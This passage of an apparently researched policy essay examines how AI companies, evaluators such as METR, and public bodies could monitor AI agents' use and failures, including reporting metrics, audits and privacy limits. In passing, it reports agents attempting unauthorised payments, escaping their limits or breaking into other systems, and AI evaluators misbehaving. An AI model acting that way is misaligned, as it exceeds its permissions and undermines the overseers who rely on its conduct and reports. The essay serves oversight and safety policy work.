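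Commercial pressure to release new models will continue. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' use and therefore its revenue, and that overlapping releases are part of staying at the frontier. Each month that a release is delayed now visibly costs the company revenue.

Some revisions are improvements, however, and a rule against them would preserve mistakes. Anthropic revised its automated research threshold in April and again in July. The July version clarified that a constant or slowing pace of progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. The company reasons that such a trend may simply continue, while the threshold is meant to detect a self-reinforcing one.

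This is a sensible definition of runaway progress but a poor trigger for the "eyes on everything" system. People can lose track of what AI is doing inside a company because it does so much of the work, whether or not overall progress is speeding up. A separate trigger based on how much research AI does with little supervision would fit that safeguard better.

A company could help readers distinguish corrections from weakened commitments by applying both the old and new wording at its next assessment and publishing both results. If only the old wording would have required a safeguard, readers would know that the revision had removed that requirement. Anthropic already publishes a list of its changes with reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that without such records, outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate change from a weaker commitment.

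### Safeguards that hide the signal

A safeguard that works also removes some of the evidence that it is needed. Suppose agents make 40 unauthorised payments a week, and the number falls to 2 after the company starts to require approval. If the logs show that agents now attempt 60 such payments a week, their behaviour has got worse, but a manager who sees only the completed payments could conclude that the requirement is no longer needed. Companies should therefore count blocked attempts as well as completed failures, and use the total number of attempts to decide when to remove a safeguard.

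Attempts may also become less frequent only because the agent has learned that a route is closed. Running the agent in a simulation without the approval step would show whether it still tends to try that route. For mild failures, the company could also lift the safeguard for a small random group of users who have agreed to it, but it couldn't do this for break-ins or weapons.

Bans create a similar blind spot. If a company bans a group of criminals and they switch to an open-weight model, their misuse no longer appears in the company's records, even though their attacks continue.

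Anthropic's trigger has this weakness because it measures the pace of progress, and some of the responses slow that pace. Suppose a new model used to take 52 weeks and would now take 26. A six-week delay makes it 32, so the pace appears to be about 1.6 times the old one instead of twice. Anthropic would have to estimate what the pace would have been without its deliberate delays. Otherwise, a successful slowdown could look like evidence that the safeguards were no longer needed.

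## Who could run the monitoring and what access they need

Only Anthropic has the data to estimate how fast its research would have gone without its own delays. Everyone else has to trust that estimate or find someone independent who can check it. The same is true of most measurements that depend on a company's records. Companies can monitor themselves, give independent evaluators access, or report standard figures to a public body. Outside researchers can work with public or donated data.

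| Who monitors | Access | Independence | Speed | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Everything it logs | None | Hours | Lowest, since it already has the data | Failures its own tools miss, or that it would rather not find |
| Evaluators with inside access | Whatever the company agrees to show | Fair, if they don't depend on the company | Weeks to months | A few scarce experts for each company | Subjects outside the agreement, and events after they leave |
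| A public body | The same counts from every company | High, if the law compels companies to report | Monthly or quarterly | High at first, to agree definitions and hire staff | Failures that nobody has defined |
| Outside researchers | Public posts, tools and donated conversations | High | Days for posts, years for large collections | Low | Business use and private agent sessions |

Companies have the best data, but even they don't see everything. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic told investors in October that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. It also disclosed that AI systems assigned to assess other models had themselves misbehaved. That is a reason not to rely much on the section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk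 from its models.

Rao and colleagues recorded more ordinary obstacles that practitioners described at the NIST workshops. Companies won't build monitoring unless customers want it, because otherwise nobody pays for it. Organisations can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the usual review of research on people. Experts are hard to hire, and long agent sessions are expensive to check.

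Government agencies have trouble hiring experts too. Whittlestone and Clark still wanted governments to do the core work themselves and contract out some technical parts, because officials would learn from doing it and could reuse the data and tools. In 2021 they predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would fund monitoring that served their own commercial interests. Their prediction was roughly right, since the largest studies of AI use now come from the companies that sell AI.

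Outside researchers can run monitoring without anyone's permission, but they have little data on agents. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that AI companies help by testing public collections of donated conversations, such as WildChat, against their private records. A company could then publish how accurate the forecasts made from a collection were without releasing anyone's conversations. Long agent sessions would be the most valuable addition to these collections.

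### What METR could see

METR has tried several kinds of access inside AI companies. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Competitors wouldn't share this information with each other, so an evaluator with access to all of them can make comparisons that none could make alone. The terms of three later reviews differed a great deal.

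| Review in 2026 | What the evaluators used | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal monitoring, July to August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had |
| Misalignment risk at Anthropic, October | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
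| The pace of research at Anthropic, November | Internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact, but METR could disclose this and whether its findings depended on the missing material |

METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

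The October review shows how inside access can change an evaluator's conclusions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so this reassurance won't last as models improve. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

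The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore know that the reviewers found the missing evidence unfavorable, but they can't examine it to decide whether METR interpreted it correctly. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review itself, so even an unredacted review can depend on evidence the public can't see.

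METR's access was limited too, because it worked only from Anthropic's report. It couldn't check the underlying records or find anything Anthropic had left out. It had been able to ask more in March, when Anthropic answered over two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

Sharing the underlying records can also make a company look at them again. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the transcripts of its fourth break-in, which its first scan had missed, while assembling records for METR.

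Anthropic reports in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has since started giving a METR team "employee-like access". That should help with missing records, provided the evaluators can choose what to look at.

### What medicine and aviation can teach

Drug regulators combine voluntary reports with active searches. Voluntary schemes such as Britain's Yellow Card are good at revealing unusual reactions, because a doctor who sees a rare form of liver failure may well suspect a new drug. They are worse at revealing an increase in a common condition. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but few doctors had reason to blame it for any particular heart attack in an older patient. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004, after a randomised trial showed the danger.

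The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later built Sentinel, a system for searching health records. Insurers and hospital systems keep their own records but put them in a common format. The FDA can then send them all the same query, such as how many people had a heart attack within 60 days of starting a drug. Each organisation runs the query on its own computers and returns a summary.

This arrangement would work well for AI. A public body could ask every large developer how many sessions last month let an agent make payments without approval, and in how many of those a safeguard blocked a payment. The developers would keep the conversations and share only the counts. They would first have to agree on what counts as a session or an approval, and building the equivalent format for health records took years.

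Sentinel can connect a treatment with its outcome because insurers' records often include both, such as a prescription and a later heart attack. Monitoring based on AI companies' records would lack this ability. Those records may include a chatbot's advice about a contract, but they rarely include the lawsuit that follows eight months later. Researchers would therefore still need surveys and trials to study delayed harm.

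In aviation, people involved in near misses can report them confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. AI engineers could likewise report directly to a body with no power to punish them, without waiting for their employer's lawyers to approve an account. Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI, though. Thousands of pilots may fly the same type of aircraft, but perhaps a dozen people work on a particular test of an unreleased model, so their managers could easily guess who made a report.

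### Current duties to monitor and audit

The EU AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Suppliers must have a written plan for this post-market monitoring, and organisations that use the systems must generally keep automatic logs for at least six months. EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't count as high-risk merely because many people use it.

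Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An annual audit can establish whether a company follows its own procedures, but it is too slow to catch a failure that spreads within weeks.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). These commitments are voluntary and come from the White House accord in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before they know what controls they are supposed to have.

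### A minimum programme

None of these duties would produce comparable monthly figures on how people use AI agents and how often the agents fail. A modest programme could do so by combining three of the four arrangements. Companies would count, evaluators would check the counts, and a public body would set the definitions and publish the results. Each large developer would send the body the following:

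| When | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| Monthly | Number of sessions in each product, split by new and experienced users and by whether an agent can spend money, send messages or change files |
| Monthly | Share of sessions with full automatic approval, and the turn length that only 1 turn in 1,000 exceeds |
| Monthly | Unauthorised actions per 100,000 sessions, with completed and blocked actions counted separately |
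| Quarterly | The graders' error rates, based on sessions that people have read |
| Quarterly | Share of important internal code changes that no person reviewed, and a list of deployments without monitoring |
| At once | A short notice, within a day of discovery, if an agent escapes its limits or enters another organisation's systems without permission |

Only a small team at the company and evaluators working on its premises would see raw records. The evaluators would draw their own samples of sessions, because a company that chose them could leave out the worst ones. The public body would receive counts and could ask the evaluators to investigate any that looked wrong.

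Reading 4,000 sessions a quarter, half flagged by the grader and half passed, would take about 333 hours at five minutes each, or two months of one person's time. Long agent sessions might take half an hour each, which would require about four full-time reviewers. Even then, finding no failures in the 2,000 passed sessions would show only that the grader misses fewer than about 150 failures per 100,000 sessions it passes. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on sessions in which an agent could do serious damage.

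The public body would publish each company's monthly rates about four weeks after the month ended, along with the definitions and any changes to them. It would publish the graders' error rates every quarter and a summary of each urgent notice once the affected organisations had fixed the weakness. Exact descriptions of unfixed security flaws would stay confidential.

The body could also connect these figures with other evidence. In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop suggest combining monitors that read models' written reasoning with long-term data on incidents and on how different industries adopt AI. No single company has all of that information.

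Publishing the figures would tempt companies to improve the numbers without improving safety. For example, a company could shorten its longest turns by having the agent stop every 20 minutes to ask a pointless question. Participants at the NIST workshops cited Goodhart's law, the general problem that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. Evaluators with access to raw sessions could spot the pointless questions, but the public body could not detect them from its counts.

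### Privacy, secrecy and candour

More detailed figures are more useful but also more likely to expose someone. Suppose one table shows that 340 people at a city's hospitals used an agent to write patient letters, and another table, which leaves out one hospital, shows 339. Anyone could work out that one person at the missing hospital did so. A minimum group size wouldn't prevent this, because both groups are large. The public body could add random noise to the counts, or decide in advance which tables to publish so that nobody could subtract one from another.

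Raw records are harder to share safely. Rao and colleagues cite research that says activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing. National statistics offices, which have a similar problem, let approved researchers study confidential census records in secure rooms, and staff check the results before researchers can take them out. In the review at OpenAI, the evaluators similarly used company devices that stayed on the premises.

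Letting evaluators take data away would give attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models, and in May, they tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both events as near misses and spent more on security.

Trade secrets limit what evaluators can publish. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions made METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he argued revealing what drives the speedup would give others "a roadmap" to go faster. This is a good reason to hide research methods but a weaker reason to hide overall estimates. For example, competitors would have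 learned very little about how to go faster from the central estimate that Anthropic left out of its public report in August.

METR limited the damage by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows readers where the gaps are, but much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion. A second evaluator could examine the same evidence and publish its own conclusion. Redactions could also expire after a year or two, when most of the secrets would be worth less to competitors.

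Companies also have reasons not to look for bad news or publish it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and argued publicly that AI companies aren't being nearly careful enough. He blamed culture more than any missing rule, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. One former employee's account can't show how common the problem is, but few people were better placed to see what went into those reports. Legal liability can push companies to disclose bad news. Anthropic admitted the gaps in its monitoring in a securities filing, where a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors.

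Evaluators have their own incentives. METR takes donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It could lose both by being too critical. So far this doesn't seem to have stopped METR from criticizing them. In May it found that one section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic still gave METR more access later in the year.

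Auditors have a stronger reason to be lenient when the company they audit chooses and pays them. Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Matias and Zhang want strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest in incident reporting, and auditors need the same standards. It would be better still if all large developers paid into a common fund and the public body assigned the auditors.

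### Models that nobody can watch

Most of this programme won't work for open-weight models, because developers have no usage records for the copies that people run themselves, and even full on-site access to a developer wouldn't give evaluators any. Rao and colleagues list the downstream effects of open-weight models among the barriers to monitoring. One workshop participant warned that people can retrain these models to produce child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations aren't watching for it.

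Many people use open-weight models through cloud companies, which could report how heavily customers use each model. Businesses that build agents on these models could send the public body the same monthly figures that the large developers send, perhaps with an exemption for the smallest businesses. Researchers can also set up decoy servers to record what attacking agents do.

Agents could also carry identifiers that show which model they use and who operates them. This would help trace an honest company's faulty agent, but a criminal would remove the identifier. When criminals run models privately, investigators will mostly have to infer this from the effects, and no public body can calculate a reliable misbehaviour rate from such evidence.

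### When monitoring becomes surveillance

People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics. The case against broad monitoring is that a system built to find AI failures could easily be used to identify users. The same search that counts conversations about medication errors could identify women who asked about abortion, or employees who asked how to report their boss. Officials might promise never to run such searches, but a later government could change the rules. Users might also stop asking sensitive questions if they thought someone was watching, which would harm them and make the records less representative.

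Removing names wouldn't guarantee users' anonymity. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the timestamps and details in an incident report about an AI agent could help someone identify the user, even if the agent's identifier reveals nothing. For example, a report that an agent booked a particular flight and then emailed a particular clinic may be enough to identify them.

Supporters of monitoring can propose several safeguards. The law could let the public body receive only counts, forbid it from giving information about individuals to the police or immigration authorities, and require companies to delete raw records after a fixed period. The body could publish every query it sends, so that journalists and privacy groups would notice if it began asking about protesters. A separate privacy regulator could have the power to refuse a query.

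These safeguards would make abuse more visible and more difficult, but a government determined to misuse the system could repeal most of them. The strongest protection is to avoid collecting the data, so the programme above records what agents did and what permission they had, but never who used them or what those users believed. Companies will still need to investigate individual accounts to stop criminals, but they should keep that work separate, with its own staff and rules. Companies also already hold users' conversations, which an authoritarian government could demand with or without a monitoring programme.
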